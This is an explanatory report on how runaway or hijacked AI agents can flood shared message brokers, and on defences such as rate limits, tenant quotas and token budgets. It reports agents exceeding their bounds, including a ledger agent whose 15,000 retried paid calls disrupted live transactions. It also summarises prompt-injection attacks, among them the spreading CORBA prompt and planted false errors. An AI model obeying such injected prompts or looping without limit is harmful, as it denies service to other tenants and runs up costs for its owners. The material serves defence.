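# Denial of service by runaway AI agents on shared message brokers, and the defences of rate limiting and tenant isolation

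## What is a shared message broker, and why do AI agents use one?

A message broker is a server that passes messages between programs and may store them for a while before delivery. Companies have run brokers for decades, and builders of AI agents now use them too, often with many teams or customers sharing one broker. An agent that is stuck in a loop, or that an attacker has taken over, can publish messages faster than the broker or the receiving programs can handle, and everyone else on that broker may then lose service. The four main defences are a limit on how fast each agent may publish, a cap on each customer's total use, a switch that stops traffic when receiving programs fall behind, and an expiry time on tasks.

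An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it act. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model receives context, selects a tool action, and repeats until it reaches a goal. That stopping condition matters most for a broker, because nobody knows beforehand how many rounds an agent will take or how many messages each round will produce. A temperature sensor that reports once a minute, by contrast, sends 1,440 messages a day.

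*Denial of service* means that people or programs entitled to use a system cannot use it, or cannot use it in time. NIST's glossary entry, *denial of service (DoS)*, covers delay as well as outright refusal, and notes that the critical delay may be milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. SNIA's *Denial of Service*, an entry in the storage industry's dictionary, similarly uses the phrase "loss of availability to authorized users". Neither definition requires an attacker, and a note in a telecommunications glossary entry, ATIS's *denial of service (DoS)*, includes "accidental or malicious causes". The ATIS glossary defines a denial-of-service *attack* as a separate sense. Accidental denial of service is a serious risk with agents. The notice from NIST lists hijacked models and planted backdoors as risks, along with the risk that an uncompromised model may still threaten availability.

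### One task, from publication to result

Suppose a planning agent needs a review of a code change. It writes the task into a message and publishes the message to a *topic*, a named channel on the broker, such as "tasks.review". The planner is the *producer*, and the three reviewer agents that read and handle messages from the topic are *consumers*. The message contains the task and the name of a second topic, where the planner expects the answer, but no reviewer's address.

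The broker appends the message to a *stream*, which is a stored, ordered log. It can also send the producer a receipt, which RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms* calls a publisher confirm. The planner can now do something else.

NATS's *Delivery and acknowledgment* describes what happens next in NATS, an open-source broker. The broker delivers the message to one of the reviewers and starts a timer, set to 30 seconds by default. Until the reviewer answers, the message is "in flight", which means it has been delivered but is still in the stream. The reviewer calls its language model, perhaps several times, publishes its findings to the planner's reply topic, and sends the broker a *confirmation* (an acknowledgement, or "ack"). The broker then counts the task as done. If the timer runs out first, the broker sends the message again, to the same reviewer or to another.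 This *redelivery* recovers tasks from crashed agents, but two agents sometimes do the same work because the timer can also run out on a reviewer that is still working.

Agents are usually slow. *EdgeCitadel* (Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi, 2026) reports 1 to 5 seconds of model time at each hop between agents, against less than 5 milliseconds for the messaging. A review that takes ten model calls can outlast a 30-second timer. According to NATS's *Ack responses and redelivery*, a consumer can restart the timer by replying that it is still working. It can also ask for another delivery, or end delivery by replying that the task can never succeed. If a developer forgets to make an agent send any of these replies, the agent will receive the same task repeatedly, because NATS does not limit redeliveries unless the operator sets a limit.

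New tasks arrive while consumers are still working through earlier ones. A consumer's *lag* is how far it is behind the newest message, which operators measure in messages or in time. A small lag is normal, but a lag that keeps growing means that producers are adding messages faster than consumers can process them.

The three reviewers shared the work, so each task went to one of them. A broker can instead copy a message to every subscriber, which suits announcements such as "a new agent has joined". A message's *fan-out* is the number of deliveries it causes, so an announcement to 50 agents has a fan-out of 50.

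*Message-Oriented Middleware Systems* (Al-Manasrah, AlSader and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open-source systems and found that there are no standard terms and that some words mean different things in different products. In NATS, for example, a topic is called a "subject", and a "consumer" is the broker's own record of how far a reader has got.

The products differ in more than their words:

- Apache Kafka is a distributed log that writes every message to disk, and a common production setting, according to Apache Kafka's documentation, keeps three copies.
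- NATS is a light server that simply forwards messages, while its extension JetStream adds the streams and redelivery described above.
- RabbitMQ, the most common implementation of the AMQP messaging standard, routes messages into queues by rules that its users set.
- Apache Pulsar keeps messages by default in a separate storage system, BookKeeper, and lets its users choose topic by topic whether to store them.
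- MQTT is a protocol for small devices and weak networks, and brokers such as Mosquitto and EMQX implement it.

### Why builders choose a broker over direct calls

The obvious alternative to a broker is a direct call, in which one agent connects to another, sends a request and waits. *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2025) notes that two common agent interfaces work this way, A2A (between agents) and the Model Context Protocol (between an agent and its tools). The paper is an expired Cisco draft that argues for a newer protocol, SLIM, so its verdict on the older brokers deserves some caution, but it concludes, more moderately, that agent systems need both direct calls and messaging.

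In a direct call, the caller must know where the other side is, and the other side must be available to answer. A broker removes both requirements. Al-Manasrah and colleagues call the first benefit space decoupling (producers and consumers need not know of each other) and the second time decoupling (they need not be online at the same time). Time decoupling is very useful for AI agents because an agent can take half a minute to produce a single answer.

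Cotal, an open standard for teams of agents on NATS, is a practical example. *Coordinating Teams of AI Agents in Real Time on NATS and JetStream* (Farah and Jonscher, 2026) reports that early prototypes by Cotal's creators had problems with the connections between agents, including what happens to a message when its recipient is busy. In Cotal, each agent has a stored inbox where messages wait until it is free. A sender can also address a role, such as "reviewer", and one available agent with that role takes the task. The paper describes exactly-once handoff, but NATS redelivers messages that are not confirmed in time, so this can hold only if the agent confirms before then.

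Solace, a broker vendor, went further and sent every message between the processes of its Agent Mesh through the broker. Solace's *The Event-Driven Mesh* explains that the agents, user entry points and tool runners each exist in an unknown number of copies, so with direct calls every component would need the address of every other. On the broker, all copies of one agent read from the same queue and each request goes to a single copy, so an operator who wants more capacity only has to start another copy. Several teams can share a broker if each puts its own prefix, called a namespace, in front of its topic names. Each team is then a *tenant*, meaning a customer, team or organisation that shares the broker with others and should not be affected by them. The prefix keeps tenants from seeing each other's messages, but they still use the same machine.

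EdgeCitadel is much smaller. Its agents run on a Mac Mini, a small PC and an Android phone, and control lamps, speakers and a television through one NATS server. They connect over MQTT, which household devices already use. A separate program subscribes to all the traffic and stores it for later audit, and because it only listens, it can crash without stopping the agents. If the agents called each other directly, each would have to report to that program itself. Zhan and colleagues' timings, from 20 trials per measure on a single host, show that messaging adds almost no delay on a quiet system, but they don't show how a crowded one behaves.

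In some designs, a language model rather than the operator writes the producers. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for homes and factories, in which the model writes new agents on request, as Python programs meant to run for months. The agents find each other through MQTT topics and never address each other by name. A dashboard draws the resulting graph, because after a few weeks of requests a person may no longer know what the system looks like.

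A broker reliably makes it possible to add, replace and observe agents, but it does not necessarily improve their work, and a task may not need many agents at all. Köhle and colleagues gave each machine in a simulated factory its own agent and let the agents talk as equals over an MQTT broker, partly so that new agents could join without changes to the old ones. They also tried a single agent that controlled every machine. The two arrangements tied for the best result, with a mean solve rate of 93% over nine production challenges. A third arrangement, in which one agent directed the others over the broker, was the only one to get past a silent conveyor fault in all ten runs.

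A broker can also imitate a direct call, in which a client sends a request and gets the answer straight back. *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for the experimental stations of synchrotrons, uses NATS rather than MQTT, Kafka or others partly because NATS has request and reply built in. This flexibility helps explain why brokers now carry so much agent traffic. Stevens (2026), in *Data center telemetry runs on NATS as it graduates from CNCF*, reports that fleets of agents are exposing the limits of messaging systems built for steadier demand. The article relies on an interview with two NATS maintainers at Synadia, who have an interest in the story because the company sells managed NATS. But the shift they describe is plausible, from a stable population of services to large numbers of short-lived programs that connect and disconnect.

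In the conference talk *5 Capabilities Your Broker Needs for Agentic Workloads*, Selvam (2026) makes the related complaint that today's brokers were not designed for consumers that are unpredictable and expensive to invoke. An ordinary program can discard a useless message at almost no cost, but an agent may need a model call to find out that the message is useless.

Decoupling also has drawbacks. All traffic now passes through the broker, and Al-Manasrah and colleagues note that a single broker is a single point of failure and has only one server's capacity. Copies of the broker on other machines reduce the first problem, and a mesh of brokers eases both. A less obvious drawback is that a busy receiver may no longer slow the sender down. In a direct call, the caller has to wait for the receiver, but a producer using a broker can get its receipt before anyone has read the message and publish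 the next one at once.

### An example platform

An imaginary platform with invented numbers makes the arithmetic of floods easier to follow. Its one broker can take in 20,000 messages a second and serves 20 tenants with 50 agents each. Each agent normally publishes 5 messages a second, and each message is 2 kilobytes. Each tenant's consumers can together handle 400 messages a second.

| | One agent | One tenant | Whole platform |
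|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Normal publishing, messages per second | 5 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Normal publishing, data per second | 10 KB | 500 KB | 10 MB |
| Capacity, messages per second | – | 400 (consumers) | 20,000 (broker intake) |
| Share of capacity in normal use | – | 62.5% | 25% |

Most of an agent's five messages a second are not tasks. *What's old is new* (Connolly, 2026) describes the Synadia Agent Protocol, in which an agent acknowledges a prompt, streams its answer in chunks, and publishes a message every 30 seconds to show it is still running. One answer can easily produce dozens of messages. Fifty agents that each spend 1 to 5 seconds on a model call complete only 10 to 50 calls a second between them, so loggers, dashboards and other ordinary programs have to handle the rest of the consumers' 400 messages a second.

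Normal traffic uses a quarter of the broker's intake capacity. Storing a single copy of all that traffic would take 864 gigabytes a day. The tenants' consumers have much less spare capacity. Suppose one tenant stops its consumers for a minute to update them. At 250 messages a second, 15,000 messages pile up. When the consumers return, they clear 400 messages a second while 250 new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 150 a second and is gone in 100 seconds. If the tenant had been publishing 390 messages a second, the same pause would have left a backlog of 23,400, shrinking by only 10 a second, and catching up would have taken 39 minutes. Above 400 messages a second, the consumers would never catch up.

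## How does an AI agent come to flood a broker, and has it happened?

AI agents do get stuck in loops, but the documented harm is mostly high bills for language models, not broker outages. This is partly because an agent usually has to wait for its model before it publishes, so one looping agent rarely produces enough messages to overload a broker. A flood requires a program that publishes without waiting for the model, a topic with many subscribers, or a large number of agents.

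### How an agent gets into a loop

The simplest cause is an error, because an agent that fails at something often tries it again. Carbowitz and Kumar (2026), in *SPOQ*, describe a mild case. Their system splits a programming project into tasks for agents that work in parallel. One of 12 agents ran the command to install a software package more than 100 times because it did not recognise that the package was already installed. The system now allows three attempts per installation command, and agents must check for an existing copy first.

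A much more expensive case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The trade press covered the report in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. A global financial company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted null value (a damaged empty field), and the tool that should have formatted the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record, and in less than an hour it made over 15,000 calls to paid services, costing about $50,000. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

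Nobody had attacked the agent. Churchill, who writes for an AI vendor, concludes that it needed a hard limit to stop it before the next paid call, because a billing dashboard shows spending only after it has happened. That seems right. Churchill's further claim that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault is less convincing, because a tester can make a tool fail on purpose and watch what the agent does next.

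Two agents can also keep each other going if each answers whatever the other sends. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone other than the agents' owner deliberately set two agents talking. They exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the words and word fragments by which providers bill for model use. The test followed an apparent accident, in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one down. That exchange wasn't a true loop, because a user had restarted it every few messages. Some of the deliberate attempts didn't produce a loop either.

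On a broker, two agents can form a loop without knowing about each other. An agent can subscribe with a *wildcard*, a pattern that matches many topics, such as "tasks.*". If it then publishes its results to "tasks.done", it receives them as new work. Loops can also form between teams. *The Webhook Your Agent Sent That Another Team's Agent Received*, an essay on shared event systems, describes a support agent that published an event called "ticket.resolved". Another team's marketing agent, which was listening for events of that name from a different product, emailed the wrong customer a discount offer. The loop ran 43 times before anyone noticed. The essay names no company and doesn't explain how the email led to the next event (perhaps the customer's reply opened a new ticket), so the story is more an illustration than evidence. But the causes it lists are familiar: generic topic names, wildcards,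 old topic names that a new team reuses, and message formats that happen to match.

Whether such a chain dies out depends on m, the average number of new messages each message causes. If m is below 1, the chain ends after 1/(1 − m) messages on average, so an m of 0.9 gives chains of about ten. If m is above 1, the chain can grow without end. Suppose three agents read a topic and each answers 30% of the messages there, including its own. Then m is 0.9. Adding a fourth identical agent raises m to 1.2, so chains can now grow without end even though none of the agents has a fault. Anyone who reviews the agents one at a time will miss this. A hop limit stops a chain after a set number of steps, whatever the value of m.

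An attacker can start any of these loops on purpose through *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in material that an agent reads, such as web pages, documents, tool results or other agents' messages. This works because language models do not reliably separate information from instructions. The planted text may tell the agent to repeat an action, or it may only imitate an error message so that the agent retries.

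### How fast can a looping agent publish?

An agent that calls its model once for every message publishes between 0.2 and 1 message a second, given EdgeCitadel's 1 to 5 seconds of model time per hop. The broker on the example platform has room for another 15,000 messages a second. Filling that capacity would take at least 15,000 such agents, and the platform has 1,000.

An agent that streams its answers in chunks publishes more messages. If each answer took one second and had 30 chunks, and the agent never paused, it would publish 30 messages a second, six times the normal rate. That would raise its tenant's total only from 250 to 275 messages a second, below the 400 that the tenant's consumers can handle.

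The documented loops were slow by this measure. Even if every one of the 60,000 tokens in *Agents of Chaos* had been a separate message, the two agents would have published only one message every 13 seconds. The ledger agent was much faster, at a little over four calls a second. An agent that waits for one model answer at a time can't work that fast, so it probably made several calls at once, or some of the calls did not involve a model. A normal agent on the example platform publishes five messages a second, so if each of the ledger agent's calls had been one message, its $50,000 mistake would not have stood out in the broker's traffic.

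The publishing rate rises when an agent writes a program, or starts a tool, that publishes by itself. At EdgeCitadel's messaging time of under 5 milliseconds, a program that waits for each message before sending the next can publish at least 200 messages a second. One such program would raise the tenant's rate from 250 messages a second to 450, and the tenant's consumers would fall behind by 50 messages every second. A program that doesn't wait can publish as fast as the network and the broker allow.

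Programs of this kind are ordinary, and in Wactorz the language model writes them on request. The mistake in such a program can be as small as retrying without a pause. The program publishes a message, gets no receipt because the broker is busy, and immediately publishes it again, which makes the broker busier.

High fan-out also lets slow agents generate a lot of traffic. Suppose a tenant's 50 agents all read one topic and try to answer every message on it. Each can answer only 0.2 to 1 message a second, so together they publish 10 to 50 a second. The broker delivers each message to the other 49 agents, which makes 490 to 2,450 deliveries a second. Each agent receives about 49 messages for every one it can answer, so unread messages pile up.

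Finally, many agents can flood a broker together. If a tool that hundreds of agents depend on fails, they may all retry at the same moment. Automatic scaling, which starts more copies of an agent when tasks are waiting, can also cause a flood. If an agent creates two new tasks for every task it handles, a single copy adds one task to the backlog per model call, at most one a second. But if the platform starts another copy for every waiting task, the number of tasks doubles each round, and at 5 seconds a round one task becomes more than 1,000 in under a minute. The model provider's limits or the customer's budget would probably stop this before the broker failed, but operators should not rely on that.

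### Prompts that spread from agent to agent

An attacker who wants many looping agents could try to infect them one by one or write a prompt that spreads. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a spreading prompt in *CORBA*, which stands for contagious recursive blocking attack.

Zhou and colleagues define an agent as *blocked* if, from some moment on, it gives the same useless response every time it reads the malicious prompt. The attack spreads because the response contains the prompt's instruction. The agent sends the response back to itself, which keeps it busy, and to its neighbours, which do the same. In theory, every agent that the first one can reach, directly or through others, ends up blocked after a finite number of steps. The instructions can look harmless, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests may still follow them.

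The experiments used AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. The agents shared their chat histories and broadcast their messages, which is similar to a broker topic that every agent reads. Zhou and colleagues gave the prompt to one random agent in groups of 3, 5 and 10, and averaged ten trials for each combination. The table shows the percentage of agents that ended up blocked.

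| Model | AutoGen, 3 agents | AutoGen, 5 | AutoGen, 10 | Camel, 3 agents | Camel, 5 | Camel, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 84 | 79 | 100 | 98 | 92 |
| GPT-4 | 77 | 86 | 66 | 90 | 88 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70 | 22 | 30 | 67 | 60 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 64 | 56 | 70 | 76 | 54 |

In these tests, CORBA reached its peak in fewer than two turns on average. Its advantage over a simpler attack is less clear than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They compared it with a plain injected command that told agents to repeat their last action 100 times and to make others do the same. With ten agents, CORBA blocked more of them than the plain command did on three of the four models, for example 79% against 52% with GPT-4o-mini on AutoGen. It did slightly worse with GPT-3.5-turbo, and in groups of three the plain command often did as well or better.

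The difference was much larger when each agent could talk only to certain others. Zhou and colleagues arranged the agents in a chain, a ring (cycle), a tree, a star with one agent in the middle, and a random network. CORBA blocked these shares, again in percent:

| Model | Chain | Cycle | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88 | 98 | 85 | 97 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | 78 | 85 | 57 | 92 | 75 |
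| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78 | 92 | 85 | 93 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 88 | 92 | 98 | 67 |

The plain command reached 72% to 82% in the star arrangement but only 32% to 57% in the others, because it tended to fade before reaching the far side of the network. CORBA peaked in about four turns in the star and four to eight in the others. GPT-3.5-turbo had looked fairly resistant in the groups of ten but did badly here, so the arrangement (or something else that differed between the two tests) matters as much as the model.

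All of these models are old, and the percentages probably don't carry over to current ones. But newer models aren't necessarily immune. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, MCP Security Bench, which found that models with stronger tool use can be less robust to attacks through their tools.

On a broker, CORBA would mostly harm the consumers. Ten blocked agents that each call a model before they publish produce at most ten messages a second, or a few hundred if they stream their answers in chunks, but they also stop doing their work. If an attack blocked 79% of a tenant's 50 agents, their useful model calls would drop from the usual 10–50 a second to 2–10, and tasks would pile up on the broker even though the producers had not sped up.

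### Planted errors and padded tool results

A false error message can make an agent waste effort. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, tested this on a recent model, Qwen3.8-Flash, using customer-service tasks from a benchmark that covers areas such as airlines, shops and telecoms. They inserted up to four false timeout errors into each task. With no errors, the agent used 179,400 tokens and completed 76% of its tasks. With four, it used 218,300 tokens, 22% more, and completed only 43%.

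The defence in *Bounded Autonomy* puts a trusted program, the gateway, between the agent and everything it uses. Before each model call, the gateway reserves the largest number of tokens the call could use. Afterwards it deducts the tokens actually used and releases the rest. Each part of a task gets one budget, which the operator calculates from normal runs, and a retry or restart does not renew it. The gateway stops any part that runs out of budget or keeps repeating itself. That part can then continue only by drawing on a small shared reserve that nobody can refill. At all times H = S + P + A, where H is the limit for the whole run, S the tokens already spent, P the tokens reserved for calls in progress, and A the tokens still available. Spending therefore can't exceed H as long as no call uses more than the gateway reserved for it.

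The defence helped only a little against four false errors. The agent used 207,200 tokens, 5.1% fewer than without the defence, and completed 48% of its tasks, five percentage points more. Across all four attack levels, the agent completed 55% of its tasks with the reserve and 31% without it. A limit that only stops agents can evidently destroy a lot of good work, because many of the agents it stops could still have finished.

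Four errors are a mild test, though, compared with the thousands of attempts the ledger agent made. A fixed budget is most valuable against that kind of loop, which would otherwise have no end. The defence also did far better against oversized tool results. When Chen and colleagues padded a single result with 512 kilobytes of repetitive text, the undefended agent used 912,800 tokens, and the defence cut this by 77%. With four smaller padded results per task, it cut token use by 22.5%, but the success rate was 43%, against 57% without the defence.

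Padding uses many tokens because an agent's software usually keeps each tool result in the conversation and sends it back to the model with every later call. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the first prompt has P tokens and every tool result has T, the model processes N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2 tokens over N calls. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 10,000, 20 calls process 1.92 million tokens, which is 1,920 times the first prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured ratios of up to 14,293 in 243 runs with six families of models. The effect was less dramatic in dollars, with the most expensive session costing $3.40 at list prices, against at most 2.5 cents for a normal one.

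Zhang and colleagues summarise several other tool attacks from 2026 that work in similar ways. *Beyond Max Tokens* draws an agent into long chains of tool calls, and reports up to 658 times the normal number of output tokens. *Clawdrain* hides the attack in a "skill", an add-on that a user installs, and reports six to seven times the normal token use in a realistic installation of the OpenClaw agent. A testing tool called AgentDoS found 36 weaknesses that could exhaust resources, across 16 of 20 open-source agents.

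These ratios measure tokens, not messages. The 1.92 million tokens in the example come from 20 calls, which might cause only 20 messages on a broker. Attacks that add calls are therefore more dangerous to a broker than attacks that make each call longer. Token budgets don't count messages either. The gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* also limits the number of tool calls, but if one permitted call starts a program that publishes in a loop, the gateway counts the program's messages only if they also pass through it.

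### Has an agent flooded a broker?

*Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed cases, from 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026, in which agents in production overran their budgets. It traces such overruns to agents that repeat a tool call until it succeeds, keep re-entering their own subtasks, or fetch the same material again because their context is full. These cases cannot be used to estimate how often overruns happen, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth among its ten main risks for language-model applications in 2026.

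Zhang and colleagues examined 95 randomly chosen public code repositories for the Model Context Protocol, the interface between agents and tools. Only 17 contained any safeguard against runaway use, and only one of those limited cost.

All of this evidence concerns model calls, tool calls and money. The marketing agent's 43 rounds took place on a shared event system, but the essay reports no outage, so the claim that a looping agent can flood a broker is an inference. The inference is strong where an agent writes or starts a program that publishes by itself, because a broker handles that program's messages like any others and a few lines of faulty code are enough to flood it. It is weak for an agent that calls its model before every message, unless fan-out or a large number of agents multiplies the messages. Outages of this kind may also be harder to recognise than overspending. A $50,000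 bill goes to the customer whose agent caused it, but a slow broker has many possible causes, and the tenant who notices the delay may not be the one whose agent is looping.

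## What does a flood exhaust, and how does it reach other tenants?

A flood usually first overwhelms the consumers of the tenant that caused it, and other tenants may not notice anything yet. They suffer once the flood uses up a resource the whole broker shares. Al-Manasrah and colleagues found that brokers can limit the use of processors, memory, network and disk. A flood can also use up the connections a server can hold open, or overload the *control plane*, the part of a broker that creates, changes and reports on streams, topics and consumers.

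| Resource | What usually fails first | Who else notices |
|---|---|---|
| Disk writes and replication | Receipts arrive late | Tenants whose streams use the same disks |
| Storage space | The broker can't store new messages | Every tenant that stores messages on the full disk |
| Memory | The broker blocks producers, or crashes | On RabbitMQ, every tenant that publishes |
| Outgoing deliveries | Messages arrive late or not at all | Tenants on the same network link |
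| Connections and subscriptions | The server refuses new connections | Any tenant whose agents connect or reconnect |
| Control plane | Requests to create or inspect streams slow down | On NATS JetStream, every tenant |

### Ten minutes of flood, three hours of backlog

Suppose one agent on the example platform starts a faulty program that publishes 3,000 messages a second. The broker's intake rises from 5,000 to 8,000 messages a second, well below its capacity of 20,000. But the tenant's consumers are overloaded. They can handle 400 messages a second and now receive 3,250, so the backlog grows by 2,850 every second. After 10 minutes, 1,710,000 messages are waiting.

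An operator then stops the agent. The consumers still have to handle the tenant's normal 250 messages a second, which leaves 150 a second for the backlog. Clearing it takes 11,400 seconds, or about 3 hours 10 minutes. Each minute of this flood adds 19 minutes of recovery (2,850 ÷ 150). If the consumers take messages in order, a task published just after the agent stops will wait 71 minutes.

Doubling the consumers' capacity would cut the recovery to about 52 minutes, because spare capacity would rise from 150 to 550 messages a second. Deleting the flood's messages would be faster still, but the operator must be able to tell them from real work, which is hard if the agent published to the shared "tasks.review" topic instead of a topic of its own.

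The delay stays within the tenant as long as each tenant has its own consumers. But suppose a single audit program reads every topic on the platform and can handle 6,000 messages a second. It keeps up with the normal load of 5,000, but when a flood raises the load to 8,000, it falls behind for all 20 tenants.

### Disk writes, storage and memory

A broker that stores messages must write each one to disk, usually on several servers. RabbitMQ's *quorum queues* do this with Raft, according to its notes on version 4.3 (RabbitMQ, 2026), and replicated NATS streams use Raft too. In Raft, a group of servers elects a leader, which puts all changes in order and sends them to the others. The leader commits a change once a majority of the group has stored it. With three servers, one slow follower causes little delay, but two servers with slow disks delay every receipt. The delay also affects other tenants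 whose streams use the same disks.

The agent in the backlog example adds only 6 megabytes a second to each copy, which a modern disk can easily handle, but larger messages can add much more. A program that publishes 200 messages a second writes 0.4 megabytes a second if each message is the usual 2 kilobytes. If it attaches a 1-megabyte document to each message, it writes 200 megabytes a second, 20 times the normal traffic of the whole platform. A limit based only on the number of messages would have the same effect in both cases.

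When messages arrive faster than the servers can agree on them, unfinished work piles up. Before version 2.14, released in April 2026, a NATS server could add entries to its Raft log faster than the group could confirm and apply them, so its memory and disk use grew. According to NATS's upgrade guide, version 2.14 limits this growth, and a leader that falls behind steps down so that a healthier server can take over. This helps if the flood has overloaded one server, but the cluster stays slow if most of its servers are overloaded. The protection is no substitute for adequate capacity, according to the guide.

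Storage space takes longer to run out. If each server had 500 gigabytes free and the broker kept every message, the 3,000-message flood alone would take about 23 hours to fill the disk. The program with the documents would take 42 minutes. Unless each tenant has a storage quota, either could fill the disk and leave the broker no space for anyone's messages.

The effect of a full disk depends on the product. In NATS 2.14 and later, a stream freezes when it hits a disk error. The server's other streams continue, and another copy of the frozen stream takes over. This works well when one file is damaged, but on a full disk every stream that tries to write should hit the same error, and the other copies have been filling up at the same rate. NATS still delivers messages that it forwards without storing.

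According to RabbitMQ, its modern versions almost always write messages to disk right away, so memory is less of a problem for backlogs than it once was. But connections, queues and messages on their way to slow readers still take up memory. If a server runs out of memory, its operating system may kill the broker, and every tenant loses service at once.

### How a RabbitMQ alarm blocks every tenant

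RabbitMQ stops all producers, not only those causing the flood, before it runs out of memory or disk space. RabbitMQ's *Memory Alarm Threshold*, from the documentation of version 4.3, describes an alarm that by default goes off when a server uses about 60% of its memory. That server then blocks every connection that publishes, and eventually the other servers in the cluster do too. RabbitMQ's *Free Disk Space Alarms* describes a second alarm, which goes off when less than 50 megabytes of disk space remain. RabbitMQ's *Memory and Disk Alarms* confirms that both apply to the whole cluster. Blocking only the producers connected to the full server would not protect it, because producers connected to other servers may be publishing to its queues.

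The server blocks a connection by no longer reading from it. Data then backs up along the network, and the producer's attempts to publish stall until they time out or fail. This is a form of backpressure, which ordinarily slows down whoever is sending too much, but here it slows down everyone, including 19 tenants on the example platform who did not cause the flood.

Programs that only consume can continue, and the alarm clears once they have taken and confirmed enough messages. This works badly for agents because most of them both consume and publish. If an agent uses one connection for both, the server stops reading from that connection and doesn't receive the agent's confirmations. AWS's *RabbitMQ on Amazon MQ*, which covers Amazon's hosted version, warns that such an agent can't receive messages either. RabbitMQ therefore recommends separate connections for publishing and consuming.

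Separate connections don't fully solve the problem. A reviewer agent, for example, may publish its findings before confirming the task, so that a crash between the two steps doesn't lose them. During an alarm it can't publish, so it doesn't confirm the task, and the broker has to keep it. If most consumers work this way, the alarm may last much longer than it would with programs that only read and confirm.

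The default disk alarm may also come too late. According to RabbitMQ's documentation for version 4.2, the disk can fill up between two checks, which are at least 10 seconds apart. The agent in the backlog example writes 60 megabytes in 10 seconds, more than the 50-megabyte margin. Once the disk is full, all writes on that server fail and the broker may shut down. A higher threshold would give more warning but would block every tenant sooner.

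Restarting the broker isn't always an option. According to AWS's *Amazon MQ for RabbitMQ*, a broker with a memory alarm may get stuck in a cycle of restarts, and customers of the hosted service can't reboot it while the alarm lasts.

### Deliveries and connections

A small flood of incoming messages can become a very large outgoing one, because the broker delivers each message to every subscriber. Suppose all 1,000 agents on the example platform subscribe to a shared status topic, and a faulty program publishes 200 messages a second to it. Those messages use only 1% of the broker's intake capacity, but the broker has to make 200,000 deliveries a second. That is 400 megabytes a second, more than three times what a 1-gigabit network link can carry, so every tenant's messages on that link arrive late. When a subscriber can't keep up, the broker has to hold its messages in memory, discard them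 or disconnect the subscriber.

Fan-out is also harder to detect than a plain flood. *SECUREVENT* (Liang, 2026) proposes a monitoring system for brokers whose attackers have valid credentials and send correctly formed messages. In a test on 3,600 five-second windows of synthetic traffic with six kinds of attack, fixed rules caught only 53% of the attack windows and were especially likely to miss attacks that used fan-out or collusion. A combination of rules and a statistical model caught 97%. Neither method raised false alarms. Percentages from synthetic traffic may not carry over to a real broker, but it is plausible that fixed rules miss fan-out, because each message is permitted and only the number of recipients is unusual.

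A broker can run out of connections even when it carries few messages. Each connection needs a *file descriptor*, a number the operating system uses to identify an open file or connection, and a server has a limited supply. When RabbitMQ has almost run out, it refuses new clients. Agents that are already connected keep working, so the first tenants affected are those whose agents have just started or have lost their connection. If agents are short-lived, this includes many tenants.

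A retry loop can exhaust a broker's connections if each attempt opens one and leaves it open. If each of the ledger agent's 15,000 calls had left a broker connection open, there would have been 15 open connections for every agent on the example platform. Subscriptions also use the broker's resources, since it must keep a record of each one and check new messages against it. AWS now sets default limits on connections, queues and several other items in its hosted RabbitMQ to keep brokers available.

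### How one application can slow every NATS account

Agents that publish very little can disrupt a broker by asking it to create things or report on them. In NATS JetStream, a group of servers called the *meta group* keeps the record of all streams and consumers. The group uses Raft, so it has a leader, the *meta leader*, separate from the leaders of individual streams. Synadia's *NATS JetStream API Request Rate High* describes how one application can overload the meta leader. Synadia sells the monitoring tool that the page promotes, but it also created NATS and knows the system well.

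According to Synadia, every request to create, delete or inspect a stream or consumer goes through the meta leader, which handles requests one at a time. Changes also need the group's agreement. Publishing, subscribing and confirming bypass the meta leader, and NATS can spread them over many servers. A stream can therefore carry millions of messages a second without adding to the meta leader's work, but 200 information requests a second are enough to slow a busy cluster measurably.

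When requests arrive too fast, the failure unfolds in steps:

1. The meta leader spends its processor time on the requests, and a query that normally takes milliseconds starts to take seconds.
2. It falls behind on its *heartbeats*, the regular signals that tell the other servers it is still working.
3. The other servers stop hearing from it and elect a new leader.
4. The new leader receives the same requests and falls behind too, so the group keeps changing leaders.

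The flood affects every account, the unit NATS uses to separate tenants. It can also disrupt ordinary messages, because the server acting as meta leader may also lead some streams, and its copies of those streams can fall behind.

None of the causes Synadia lists is malicious. One is an application that creates a temporary consumer for each request and then lets it expire. At 500 requests a second, that makes 1,000 control-plane operations a second. The example platform could reach that rate without any fault. Its 1,000 agents together make between 200 and 1,000 model calls a second. If each agent created and removed a consumer for every call, the meta leader would have to handle 400 to 2,000 operations a second, while the message traffic would look normal.

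Monitoring is another cause. A dashboard that checks 200 streams every second produces 200 requests a second. Operators who suspect a flood may well check their streams more often, which adds to the load.

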